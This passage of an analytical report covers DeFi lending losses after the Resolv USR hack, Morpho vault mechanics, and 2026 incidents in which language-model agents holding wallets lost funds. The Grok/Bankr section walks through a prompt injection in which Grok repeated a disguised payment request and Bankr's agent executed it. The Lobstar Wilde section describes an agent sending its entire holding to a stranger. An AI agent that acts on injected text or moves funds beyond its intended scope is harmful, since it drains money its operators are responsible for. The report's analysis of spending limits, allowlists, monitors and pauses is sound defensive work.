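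Depositors in the vaults bore the loss at first, but how it was divided among them depended on the vault's version. In version 1.0, bad debt lowers the share price for everyone. In version 1.1, the share price stays flat and the last depositors to withdraw take the loss. If a version 1.1 vault has $8 million in good loans and $2 million in worthless ones, the first $8 million of withdrawals are paid in full and the remaining depositors get nothing.

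A monitor that tracks only the share price would therefore miss the loss. Trading Strategy's *Resolv USDC* shows that vault in July 2026 with $1.03 million of reported assets and a share price of 1.083 USDC, which had not fallen. Chaos Labs had counted $1.02 million of exposure in the same vault, so almost all of those assets may have been loans to the broken markets.

Gauntlet opened a compensation payout of 4.37 million USDC and Re7 opened one of 223,000 USDC, according to The Defiant's *Re7 Labs Opens $223K USDC Compensation Pool for USR Exploit Victims*. The two total $4.59 million, close to the lower estimate of the bad debt. Gauntlet had said earlier that it would set up a claim contract if it recovered money from the incident, so some of its payout may have come from Resolv rather than from Gauntlet's own funds.

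Paul Frambot, a co-founder of Morpho, said that about 15 of roughly 500 vaults with more than $10,000 in deposits had significant exposure, and that these were designed for high-risk strategies, according to Coinlive. The small number of exposed vaults supports Morpho's claim that keeping markets separate contains damage. His description of them as high-risk is harder to accept, because the vault with the biggest reported loss was called USDC Core. Losses were larger outside Morpho. The lending protocol Fluid had over $10 million of bad debt and promised to compensate its users in full.

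### When a fixed price makes sense

Curators fixed the price of USR at $1 to protect borrowers from liquidation during brief price drops. Suppose someone has borrowed 85 cents against each USR, with a liquidation threshold of 91.5%, and a large sale pushes USR down to 90 cents for an hour. An oracle that follows the market gives a health factor of 0.97, so a liquidator takes the collateral and the borrower loses the liquidation bonus. With the price fixed at $1, the health factor stays at 1.08 and the loan isn't liquidated. Aave's fixed price for USDe had protected borrowers this way during the crash of October 2025.

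Traders can also exploit a fixed price during a brief dip, by buying the token at 90 cents and borrowing 91.5 cents against it. But if the token returns to $1, the loans have enough collateral again and the lenders lose nothing. Whoever fixes the price is therefore betting the lenders' money that the token will recover. If it doesn't, the loss grows with every dollar that reaches the market while the price is wrong. Such a bet had already failed in January 2025, when MEV Capital fixed the price of another dollar token, USD0++, in a Morpho vault.

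Unusually, the fixed price turned out to be right for loans made before the Resolv hack. The attack left the assets backing USR untouched, and by late March Resolv had redeemed $77 million of pre-hack USR at full value for approved holders. On the lending protocol Lista DAO, borrowers repaid $8.4 million of $8.6 million in USR-related loans without loss, according to EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout*. Liquidating them at 30 cents would have caused heavy losses for people whose collateral was good. The problem was the new loans, because Resolv had not promised full-value redemption to anyone who bought USR after the hack.

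An oracle could treat the two differently by returning $1 while the market price is within, say, 5% of that, and no price otherwise. Since a missing price stops new borrowing and liquidation on Morpho, this would have blocked the trade in the first table and the third step of the forced-deposit attack. Existing borrowers would have been about as safe from liquidation as they were with the fixed price, but they couldn't have withdrawn collateral without repaying in full.

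This has its own weakness, because anyone willing to push down the price in a thin exchange pool could freeze the market for a while. A freeze also doesn't repair loans that are already bad.

RLP was mispriced for a different reason. Its oracle calculated a value from Resolv's reserves once a day and still gave $1.29 when the token traded at $0.52. Robdog points out that the calculation left out the 80 million new USR. More frequent updates would have helped only if the formula also counted those new claims on the reserves.

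### What Morpho and the curators changed

By 31 March, the timelocks had expired and Gauntlet had removed the Resolv markets from its Core and Frontier vaults. It also closed several other vaults to new deposits. According to DL News' *Onchain asset manager kpk declares ‘zero loss to depositors‘*, kpk planned faster automatic triggers and closer links to alert services.

Morpho now recommends an automated kill switch, a program with the allocator role that empties the supply queue when an oracle's price is well above the market price. It also points curators to its second-generation vaults, which are immune to forced deposits if they lend directly to Morpho's markets through the latest adapter. A second-generation vault that deposits into a first-generation one is still exposed, up to the amount it has deposited there.

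The Public Allocator works differently in the newer vaults too, whether or not Resolv prompted the change. In the old version, a market's allowance for inflows grew again whenever the allocator moved money back out. Morpho's current *Public Allocator* guide describes a fixed ceiling on how much the market may hold after a move. Curators can also charge the caller a percentage of the amount moved, which goes to the vault's depositors. A 1% charge would not have discouraged anyone in March, when a trader made about 71 cents on every dollar borrowed.

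The ceiling has to be a fixed amount of money, because a temporary deposit can raise a percentage limit. If a $10 million vault limits a market to 5%, the limit is $500,000. Someone who briefly deposits $90 million raises it to $5 million, moves that much into the market and withdraws the deposit, leaving half of the original vault in a market that was limited to 5%. None of the allocator's listed controls checks the collateral's value, so curators have to set each ceiling at an amount they could afford to lose.

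## Language-model agents that hold wallets: losses in 2026

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $320 worth of a token and instead sent its entire holding, nominally worth about $440,000. On 4 May, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to order a payment of tokens worth about $174,000 from a wallet linked to its account. Language models selected these transactions, whereas the agents in the earlier cases followed fixed rules.

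### From text to transaction

A language model can't sign or send anything. It produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into a transaction. Suppose an agent has to repay 1,000 USDC of a loan:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, recent messages, and data such as prices and balances. The model receives all of this as one text, so a sentence in a stranger's message can work as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.
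2. The software adds memory, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the saved notes leave out a second loan, the model plans as though that loan didn't exist.
3. The model writes a tool call, which names a function and fills in its inputs, here "repay", "USDC" and "1,000". The software can check that the amount is a number, but 1,000,000 would pass that check too.
4. The wallet signs the transaction with its key and sends it to the network. The signature proves only that the key approved the payment.

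Algithami sorts such systems by how much they do without a person. Some only read blockchain data, some draft transactions for a person to sign, some spend within delegated limits, and some sign on their own. In a fifth pattern, several agents pass work to one another. Lobstar Wilde signed on its own, and the Grok loss involved two agents.

### Lobstar Wilde gives away everything

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave the agent Lobstar Wilde an X account, access to trading protocols and $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its task was to turn this into $1 million. In his own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash says he told the agent to be itself and have fun.

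Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to it. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money on X. On 22 February, someone asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. At 16:32 UTC the agent sent him 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, according to Chloe (2026) in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*.

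The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes. SolanaFloor reports that he got around $40,000 for all of them, because the sale was far too large for the exchanges. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens and could hardly have got much more in a quick sale, so the real loss was probably much closer to $40,000 than to $440,000. Pash says the publicity brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

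### A decimal error or a missing balance?

According to Pash, the trouble began with a crash. The language model's provider rejected a message in the agent's conversation because a tool name was longer than 200 characters. Every new request included that message, so every request failed. The agent had done nothing for over six hours when Pash noticed.

OpenClaw, the framework that ran the agent, keeps memory in three places: the current conversation, text files that it adds to each new session, and a searchable index of those files. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw has the model save important facts to the files, then replaces older messages with a summary. The crash happened before this save, and writing the summary requires a working call to the model.

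Pash started a new conversation and told the agent to read the old one. The agent recovered its personality from the files and its habit of giving tokens away from the old messages. It then bought about 4 SOL worth of LOBSTAR, looked up its balance and treated all 52 million tokens it held as the new purchase.

ForkLog relays a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggests that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number and sent a thousand times as many. Such errors are easy to make because blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of a tiny unit, and the number of decimal places varies between tokens. SOL has nine and many Solana tokens have six, so confusing the two makes the amount wrong by a factor of exactly 1,000.

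Chloe lists both as failures in the same incident, but either would explain the transfer without the other. Pash's account fits better, mainly because the agent sent everything it had, and a misplaced decimal point would have produced the wallet's whole balance only by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's logs, while Branch seems to have worked backwards from the amount. Prices are little help in choosing between the accounts. The request was for about $320, and 52,439 tokens were worth $440 if the whole holding was worth $440,000, or $250 if it was worth the $250,000 that ForkLog gives.

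Pash benefits from attention to the agent, so his word isn't proof. But anyone can check his explanation on the blockchain. If it is true, there should be a purchase of about 4 SOL shortly before the transfer, whereas the decimal theory doesn't require such a purchase.

"Lost memory" is also a slightly misleading description. The agent read the old conversation, which by Pash's account included its earlier balance checks, so the information probably still existed and the agent failed to use it. The correct balance was also on the blockchain throughout. If the agent had checked it before and after buying, the difference would have been the amount to send.

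Pash found out about the transfer when people tagged him on X, and by then he couldn't reverse it. His last good chance to prevent it was at the restart, when he could have asked the agent what it owned and checked the answer against the wallet.

### Which limits would have worked

A cap on the dollar value of a single payment would have stopped the transfer, as long as the wallet enforced it and the model couldn't change it. Bankr, the wallet service in the May case, now sets a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, according to Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*. That limit would have allowed a $320 gift but blocked a transfer of the whole holding, even if the wallet valued the holding at only the $40,000 it could have sold for. Lobstar Wilde paid several people $500 each for running errands later that day, so it needed a higher daily limit than Bankr's, but a $5,000 limit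 would also have blocked the transfer.

A list of approved recipients would also have blocked the payment, but giving money to strangers was most of what this agent did. Keeping only a little money in the wallet, a common precaution, would have failed because strangers added tokens nominally worth almost nine times the $50,000 that Pash put in.

### Grok and Bankr: a wallet without an operator

Bankr lets people trade by writing messages on X. Its wallet provider, Privy, creates a wallet for an X account as soon as the account contacts Bankr, which is how Grok's account got one. Bankr said in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered Grok's wallet.

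Bankr's software treated Grok's posts as instructions. Anyone on X can prompt Grok to post, so any user could try to send instructions to the wallet, and no operator was responsible for the wallet.

Grok's wallet had received the money almost by accident. In March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a token and launched its suggestion, DebtReliefBot (DRB), through Bankr. Fees from DRB trading then went to Grok's wallet. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) recounts that, on the same day, someone manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ether of those fees. To prevent a repeat, Bankr stopped responding to Grok altogether. Within a week, the wallet had collected over $600,000 more.

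Bankr later rewrote its agent and left out that block. On 4 May 2026, an attacker sent Grok a disguised payment request. Grok repeated it in plain English in a public reply, and Bankr's agent treated the reply as a command and transferred three billion DRB out of the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar range. The attacker quickly moved and sold the tokens, and the X account that sent the request disappeared within minutes.

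A membership token in Grok's wallet had unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. BeInCrypto says the attacker sent the token as a gift, while CryptoSlate says the attacker found it already there. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger expanded the wallet's permissions just by sending it a token, much as outsiders could force deposits on Morpho's vaults.

*A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* (Live Bitcoin News) identifies a blockchain transaction that confirms the payment but doesn't show the messages that caused it. The attacker's post was gone before CryptoSlate could read it, so the reconstruction depends on Bankr's statements and other people's posts. The security firm QuillAudits (2026) classifies a $170,000 loss at Bankr that month as a case of compromised keys. If this is the same incident, the classification is misleading, because according to Bankr nobody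 stole a key.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB's community. If the funds were worth $174,000, the remaining 20% is about $35,000. Technical safeguards did not recover any of the money. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some of the DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force described it as theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

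### Controls that nobody was there to switch on

After the loss, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed to a setting that stops its agent from acting on replies on X and would have prevented the payment. BeInCrypto says the setting is new, while CryptoSlate says it already existed. The discrepancy hardly matters for this wallet, because an account owner has to turn the setting on and nobody was acting as the owner.

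Only the default settings matter for a wallet like that. At the current default limit of $500 a day, moving $174,000 would take almost a year. Bankr applies the limit when it broadcasts a transaction, and according to its documentation, only someone logged in through the website can change the limit. An agent with only an access key therefore can't raise its own limit, whatever anyone persuades it to write. Bankr also rejects a payment if it can't find a price for the token, which affects thinly traded tokens like DRB.

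Ordinary testing would probably have prevented the loss too. Bankr knew about the 2025 attack and could have tried a similar message on the rewritten agent before releasing it.

### How well do these agents do the actual job?

Neither agent was rebalancing a portfolio or protecting a loan when it lost funds, so the losses don't show how well agents do treasury work. Much of the growth in Lobstar Wilde's holdings, from $50,000 to over $300,000, came from fees on a token that strangers had created and were trading, so it isn't evidence of trading skill.

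In April 2026, Spadea and Seneviratne published a proper experiment on a liquidation-prevention framework, though the framework doesn't use a language model. Using data from Aave's market on the Polygon network, mostly from 2023 and 2024, they ran two simulations for each user. The first replayed the user's real later transactions, and the second added a repayment or deposit by the agent before those transactions. Without the agent, 1,693 users were liquidated. The agent prevented 1,470 of those liquidations, or 87%.

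That rate is high, but it is compared with doing nothing. Despite the paper's claim to beat fixed triggers, the experiment did not test a fixed-trigger bot on the same loans. Such a bot might also have saved most of them.

The agent could only repay debt or add collateral, both of which raise the health factor, so the finding that it never made a loan worse is also not very impressive. It could do harm only by using up money that the user needed later.

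The paper reports that the predictor was 69% accurate. If this measures how often it correctly forecast whether a user would be liquidated, always predicting "no liquidation" would have scored 65%, because 3,189 of the 4,882 users were never liquidated in the runs without the agent. Much of the agent's success may therefore come from the extra money rather than the forecasts. By default, the agent recommends a deposit even for users it classifies as safe. The results don't include how much money the rescues took. Because the agent doubles the amount until the user is out of danger, it can spend almost twice what a rescue needs.

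The simulator reproduced 75% of real liquidations, but only when it treated some loans as unsafe at health factors of up to 1.10. With the true threshold of 1, it reproduced 42%. Spadea and Seneviratne also removed liquidations that happened too fast for any transaction to get through, which are the ones a borrower most needs help with in a crash.

Evidence on language-model agents is much less systematic. Gauntlet's Aria is the most relevant live example, but the number of alerts it has handled doesn't show how many it judged correctly. ForkLog recounts an anecdote about an executive, Kevin Xu, who gave an AI assistant called Clawdbot a portfolio to turn into $1 million. The assistant tried 25 strategies, wrote over 3,000 reports and lost everything. ForkLog doesn't say how much it lost or over what period.

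| Agent | Type | Setting | Compared with | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation-prevention framework | Statistical model | Simulation | No intervention | 1,470 of 1,693 liquidations prevented | Its developers |
| Aria | Language model, with human approval | Live | Nothing | Over 450 alerts triaged | Gauntlet |
| Lobstar Wilde | Language model | Live | Nothing | $50,000 became over $300,000, much of it from fees | Its developer |
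| Kevin Xu's assistant | Language model | Live | Nothing | Lost everything | ForkLog |

None of these results comes from an independent check or compares a language model with a fixed rule doing the same work. Spadea and Seneviratne also mention a Glama.ai service that uses language models to analyse liquidation opportunities on Aave, but they cite no results for it. Algithami, who surveyed 317 works, proposes a common set of benchmarks for agents that transact on blockchains.

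A fair test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could use the same simulator and the same loans to test a fixed trigger, the statistical model and a language model, then report how many liquidations each prevented and how much money each spent. A language model's slowness is less of an obstacle here than in the races between liquidation bots, because a borrower whose health factor is drifting down over several days can wait a few seconds for an answer.

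### Which failures need a language model?

Most of what went wrong in these two cases could also happen with a simple script. A script can send a wallet's whole balance when it should send only the latest purchase, or use the wrong number of decimals. Lobstar Wilde mixed up a $320 purchase with a balance that had built up over days, much as Aave's price-cap agent paired a rate with a date that didn't match it. Unlimited authority is an old problem too, as with Resolv's minting key. Programmers can also lose a safeguard when they rewrite any software.

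Prompt injection requires a language model. An attacker can feed a liquidation bot a false price, but no message will make it pay a new address unless it was programmed to accept such orders. A language model may treat any text in its prompt as an order, including text written by another model. Bankr's original block used ordinary code to ignore Grok, so it didn't depend on the agent's judgment.

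An attacker may not need a disguise. The man who asked Lobstar Wilde for money just told a story, and the agent was free to pay anyone. Paying a stranger for an unverified reason was normal behaviour for this agent, and its mistake was the amount. An operator who gives a treasury agent similar freedom should expect people to take advantage of it.

Language models are also harder to test. One trial run would have revealed the Aave error, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one successful run is much weaker evidence that it works. If an agent sends the wrong amount once in every 1,000 payments, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. If each error empties a $1 million wallet, the average loss is $1,000 per payment. A $500 limit reduces that to at most 50 cents.

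Crashes are harder to classify, because a restarted script can also work from an old balance. Unlike a script, though, the agent in February was writing in its usual style within minutes of the restart, and Pash took this to mean that it had recovered. A script's operator, without that cue, would have had to check the balances.

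## Which limits, monitors and stop mechanisms have been tried

A limit of $500 per payment would have blocked both large payments that language-model agents made in 2026, without human supervision. Some other tools work only if a person cancels a pending change, and others take effect only after money has moved. Nearly all of these tools check the transaction, not how the agent chose it, so they suit both agents that follow fixed rules and those that use a language model.

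### A wallet that accepts only certain transactions

Many organisations keep their funds in a Safe, a smart-contract wallet that several owners control together. Gnosis Guild's Zodiac Roles Modifier is an add-on that lets an agent send transactions from a Safe without being one of its owners. It rejects any transaction whose contract, function or inputs the owners have not allowed.

The add-on's largest user is karpatkey, now called kpk, the curator whose agent cut a vault's cap after the Resolv hack. *The Smart Contracts Defending Access to Your Funds* (0x9037…24Aa, 2025), a post by a reviewer who had worked with karpatkey, reports that the firm managed $1.7 billion in July 2025. Spectra's *Access Control and Roles* describes vaults built on the same add-on.

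Suppose a treasury holds $10 million in a Safe and wants an agent to earn interest on its USDC. Its owners could write this policy:

| What the wallet checks | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Contract | Aave's main lending pool |
| Function | Supply and withdraw |
| Token | USDC |
| Recipient | The treasury's own wallet |
| Amount | Supplies use up an allowance of at most $1 million, which refills by $500,000 a day |
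| Frequency | Four supplies a day |

At 09:00 the allowance is full, and the agent supplies $600,000 to Aave for the treasury. The transaction passes every check, so the wallet sends it, leaving $400,000 of the allowance. At 10:00 a planted message leads the agent to try to withdraw the $600,000 to a stranger's address. The contract, function and token are on the allowlist but the recipient isn't, so the transaction fails and the money stays in Aave.

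The recipient check is easy to forget. Aave's withdraw function lets the caller choose the recipient, so a policy that checked only the contract, function and token would have allowed the withdrawal to the stranger.

Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* explains that a failed transaction does not count against the allowance, and that a single budget in dollars can cover several tokens if a price source converts them. The refill rule lets the agent supply $1.5 million within minutes if it spends the full allowance just before a refill and the refilled amount just after.

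The policy can't prevent a bad transaction that follows its rules. The agent could supply $1 million to a pool at 100% utilisation and then be unable to withdraw it. If the owners also allow swaps, the agent could swap a permitted amount between permitted tokens at a terrible price.

Such lists also need upkeep. The ENS DAO, the organisation behind Ethereum's naming service, has karpatkey manage its endowment under such permissions, and its token holders vote on changes. For the update proposed in ENS DAO's *[EP 5.14] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, karpatkey tried the new permissions on a test Safe and hired ThirdGuard to review them. ThirdGuard reported no material findings, one warning and one informational note. This is better than no review, but karpatkey chose the reviewer, and reviewing the list doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack.

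A later proposal by coltron.eth, in *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, removes permissions that karpatkey no longer needs and disables an old version of the add-on. Because even these changes need a vote, old permissions tend to stay in force for a while, and an agent that needs a new permission to exit a failing market may not get it in time.

### Known recipients and the language model

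Payments are harder to restrict than deposits, because the recipient changes. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a gate that sits between a language model and its tools and enforces rules compiled from a written policy. One rule allows payments only to recipients who already appear in the transaction history. In 183 attack trials, the agent tried to make a call with the attacker's account or credentials, and the gate blocked every such call. It also stopped an attempt to split a payment into three instalments of $10,000 by blocking the first.

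The gate let through payments that an attacker diverted to a recipient already in the history. An operator who pays a hundred suppliers therefore still needs an amount limit for each one, or a second check on each payment's purpose.

### Limits on how much can move, and how fast

Spark, whose savings vaults keep only a small cash buffer, runs an automated treasury system that moves money between lending protocols and networks. Spark tells auditors to assume that an attacker has full control of the relayer, the address its planning software uses to send transactions. The contracts must then keep the money inside the system and limit how much the relayer can move. At any moment the amount available is the smaller of

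- the maximum
- the amount left after the last transaction + slope × time since then

where the slope is the speed at which the limit refills. With a maximum of $10 million and a slope of $1 million an hour, an attacker can move $10 million immediately and another $1 million every hour. If someone freezes the system after 30 minutes, the total is $10.5 million; after 21 hours, it is $31 million. A quick response therefore makes little difference to the first $10 million, and only a lower maximum would.

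Spark doesn't necessarily lose all the money an attacker moves. If every transfer were a swap that lost 0.5%, the attacker who had 30 minutes would cost Spark $52,500. But an attacker who only wants to do damage can swap the same money back and forth, losing some each time, so the limit has to count every transfer, not just the net change.

Independent reviewers have examined this system more closely than most others. ChainSecurity's *Spark ALM Controller* finds a high level of security, with the usual warning that an audit can't find every flaw. Cantina's *Spark Liquidity Layer* (2024) recommends separate limits for each destination network, because one overall limit lets an agent send everything to the riskiest network. ChainSecurity found that rate limits were the only technical bound on a backup withdrawal route, and that safety also depended on governance setting them conservatively.

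Consumer wallets offer simpler limits. *I-HITL* (2026) describes agent wallets from Circle, the company that issues USDC, in which users can cap spending per transaction, day, week or month and list permitted addresses. Changing a cap requires a passcode that Circle emails to the owner, which is weak protection if the agent can read that email. The Sui blockchain has built allowances into its framework, with a lifetime cap, a limit per period and a start date.

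The same idea can limit how many tokens are created. ZK Nation's *Minter Mods Overview* describes a limit on how many tokens a party can mint in a day, week or month. If Resolv's key could have created only 5 million USR a day, the thief would have had 5 million to sell that night instead of 80 million, but large customers would sometimes have had to wait.

Separate market caps can also add up to too much exposure to one token. A vault with a $2 million cap on each of five markets that accept xUSD could lend $10 million against it. According to Morpho, its second-generation vaults let a curator cap the total that depends on one collateral token, oracle or protocol, so a $3 million cap on xUSD would apply across all five markets. That cap wouldn't cover a market that accepts deUSD, even though most of deUSD's backing was a loan to Stream, the company that issued xUSD. Caps also don't help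 against money that outsiders force in, as happened with first-generation vaults after the Resolv hack.

### Running the transaction first

A simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows what would change. ENS proposals link to one so that voters can see the effect of new permissions. Simulations cost almost nothing, but somebody has to test the right case and compare the result with what it should be. Chaos Labs had not tested the right case with Aave's price caps.

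The blockchain can also change between the simulation and the real transaction. Suppose the treasury simulates selling $1 million of its own token and expects to receive $909,000, but another trader sells first and the treasury gets $700,000. A post-condition prevents this by adding a test to the transaction itself, such as requiring the wallet to gain at least $900,000. If the test fails, the blockchain cancels the whole sale.

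*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents that combines simulation, value limits and post-conditions. In two families of attack, the guard refused all 20 attempts before signing because the loss would have far exceeded the limit. In another family, nine of ten attempts went through, and only the session budget capped the loss. According to the paper, these rates apply to the kinds of attack tested and don't predict results against real attackers. The nine successful attacks are a reason for operators to set the session budget at an amount the treasury can afford to lose.

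A whole network can also apply such tests. On Linea, a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum, the computer that orders transactions can check each one against rules that a protocol has registered, and drop any that break them. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, say that this system, made by the firm Phylax, has no false positives by construction. That is true only in the sense that the system blocks exactly what the rule forbids, and the rule may be wrong.

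One example is a rule that no single transaction may expose a healthy account to liquidation. In a crash, an accurate oracle update does this to many accounts, so the rule needs an exception for price updates. A broad exception would also have let through Aave's faulty price cap. The approach gives the operator of the computer that orders transactions the power to drop other people's transactions.

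### A second signer

A second signature protects against a stolen key, and against a mistake if the second signer checks something the first did not. Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* recommends that at least four of six people sign for a vault's owner and two of four for its curator. It lets a bot with a single key act as the allocator, because moving money among approved markets has to be quick.

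The usual drawback of requiring multiple signatures is delay. Resolv put this delay in the wrong place, requiring four signatures to pause the protocol but only one to create tokens. Operators can keep routine work fast by requiring a second signature only above a certain amount. That threshold should apply to the day's total, or an agent can stay below it by splitting a payment.

Signers may also approve something they don't understand, as members of Drift's council seem to have done. According to *Proof-Gated Signing*, a common proposal is to have a language model review transactions. The reviewer should see the decoded transaction and the operator's original task, but not the messages the agent has read, since one planted message could mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

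### Waiting periods and people who can cancel

A timelock is useful only if someone examines the change while it waits and has the power to stop it. Morpho's second-generation vaults give that power to a sentinel and make only the risky changes wait:

| Role | Can do at once | Must wait to do | Damage if someone steals the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Replace the curator, add or remove sentinels | – | Full loss of control |
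| Curator | Lower caps | Raise caps, add or remove links to markets, change allocators and fees | Riskier lending, but only after the wait |
| Allocator | Move money within the caps | – | Money in the worst approved market |
| Sentinel | Lower caps, withdraw money from markets, cancel the curator's pending changes | – | Lost interest and blocked changes |

Morpho calls the damage from a stolen sentinel key minimal, which seems about right for financial losses. If a thief moved a vault's $100 million out of its markets and it earned nothing for three days, depositors would lose about $41,000 in interest at 5% a year. But the thief could also cut every cap to zero. The curator would have to wait out the timelock to raise the caps again, and the thief could keep cancelling those increases until the owner removed the sentinel.

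Morpho understates the risk of a stolen allocator key. It says the theft may lead to lower returns or temporary shortages of cash, because the allocator can use only approved markets. But after the Resolv hack, vaults lost millions in a market that their curators had approved.

The owner is the weak point of this design because it can replace the curator without waiting. Steakhouse Financial's *Supervisor v2* describes a contract that addresses this for vaults curated by Steakhouse. The contract holds the owner's role and sends important changes through a fixed timelock, during which guardians can veto them. It is also a permanent sentinel and can't remove itself from that role.

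Many vaults have no such protection. In early November 2026, a running count in ASPERN's *Steakhouse Prime EURCV, Morpho Vaults V2 on Ethereum* listed 89 vaults, holding $1.73 billion, as under one key with no guardian. They held about 15% of the money in the 506 vaults whose control ASPERN had checked. The other 3,395 vaults, which it had not checked, held only $449 million in total.

There is much less evidence on how often a veto stops a harmful change. The faulty oracle passed Moonwell's voting process, which then delayed the repair. Morpho lets changes that reduce risk take effect at once and makes changes that increase it wait. That rule would not have solved the problem, because nobody can tell from a new oracle's form alone whether it makes a protocol safer or more dangerous.

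### What monitors detect

Monitors read transactions and raise an alarm when one looks wrong. Their developers report excellent results, mostly on attacks that had already happened:

| Detector | Attacks | False alarms | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFiScope | 147 of 153 reports correct | None in 96,800 normal transactions | 2.5 seconds |
| FlashGuard | 20 of 20 past attacks found | 0.074% of transactions | 0.15 seconds |
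| GenDetect | 738 found | 3% | 77 hours for the whole dataset |

*Detecting Various DeFi Price Manipulations with LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that its detector, DeFiScope, raised no false alarms among 96,800 transactions and took 2.5 seconds per transaction. The false-alarm result is impressive, but the true rate could still be about 30 per million. The detector is fast enough to finish within one Ethereum block but not within one Base block.

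FlashGuard, from *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025), also tries to disrupt a suspicious transaction before it enters a block. A false alarm rate of 0.074% means 740 false alarms per million transactions, and each can make an ordinary user's transaction fail.

The false-alarm rate in *GenDetect* (2026) depends on how it counts trades by bots that profit from the order of transactions. The detector raised 2,679 alerts, of which 738 were attacks, 79 were false alarms and 1,862 were these bot trades. *GenDetect* doesn't count the bot trades as false alarms. If they are also removed from the total, 10% of the remaining alerts were false. For an operator who doesn't want to be woken by such trades, 72% of all alerts were false.

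*DeFiFusion* (2026) reports that its detector missed three attacks, all of which resembled ordinary high-value activity. That is a concern for treasuries, whose normal transactions are large. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) points out that a monitor has no time to act if an attacker deploys a contract and uses it within one block.

These detectors look for attacks on protocols. An operator may also want to know when its own agent behaves strangely, such as by making payments of an unusual size or at unusual times. Cantina, a security firm with an interest in selling such services, says systems that monitor for this are still at an early stage. They also need a history to compare with, which Aave's price-cap agent lacked when it failed on its first update.

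The best-documented success of a commercial monitor came when attackers exploited the exchange Balancer in November 2025. According to Elem and Talmon, Hypernative detected the attack, and a pause then contained the loss in the newer pools. They write in the text that Balancer's team triggered the pause, but describe it as automatic in their table. The alert didn't help older pools with the same flaw, because their pause function had expired by design.

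### How much do pauses save?

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could in principle have helped in 601 of them. Someone used one in 130 cases. For 52 of these, they checked the timing and outcome in detail:

| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team's own key holders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38% |
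| A council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Success seems to mean the share of the money that the intervention saved or recovered. The table doesn't show that slower interventions work better, because two of the five votes followed an earlier freeze of the money, and five votes and nine councils are too few for a firm comparison. The votes and councils may also have faced slower incidents. The times make responses look faster than they were, because both measures that Elem and Talmon define start with an alert or later, which leaves out the time before anyone notices an attack.

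Interventions that stopped a whole protocol or network typically saved little. Their median success was 10%, though a few excellent results raised the average to 40%. Narrower interventions, which froze one function or account, had a median of 26% and an average of 44%, and did less harm to other users.

Narrow tools can fail, though. After the Balancer attack, the network Sonic froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds there were lost. The freeze blocked only direct transfers, so the attacker signed approvals that let another address move the tokens.

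Elem and Talmon weigh the benefits of an emergency power against its costs:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum over possible incidents of probability × (time to contain × loss per hour + disruption)

The standing cost covers what people lose by having to trust whoever holds the power, even if nobody uses it. Suppose an attack that costs $2 million an hour has a 5% chance of happening each year. A single key holder who acts an hour sooner than a council would save $100,000 a year on average. If the same key could empty a $100 million treasury, a 0.1% yearly chance of theft would cancel that saving.

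Their formula counts disruption only once, however long a pause lasts. That doesn't fit a lending protocol, where lenders are exposed to further price falls for as long as liquidations are off.

### Powers that can only reduce risk

A key that can stop an agent but can't spend money is much less attractive to a thief. Morpho's sentinel holds such a key, and so does Spark's freezer, which can halt everything the relayer does. Such a role is the natural one to connect to an automatic alarm, as kpk did when its program cut a cap after a price alert. If the alarm is false, the vault misses some interest until the curator can raise the cap again. A false alarm that pauses liquidations or withdrawals across a protocol does far more harm, so a pause of that kind needs a better detector or a person to confirm it.

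Freezing Spark's controller can also block a rescue, because the relayer can then no longer withdraw money from a failing market. An operator therefore needs a separate way to withdraw, and should test it before an emergency.

The power to stop a protocol may also expire or be given up voluntarily. Balancer's power to stop its pools had expiry dates, which reassured users that nobody could interfere with their pools indefinitely but meant that older pools could no longer be stopped. StakeWise, a staking protocol, used an emergency power to recover $20.7 million after the same attack, then began a vote to give up that power. Elem and Talmon suggest that such powers expire only after a protocol has passed agreed security tests.

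### The earlier cases against the tools

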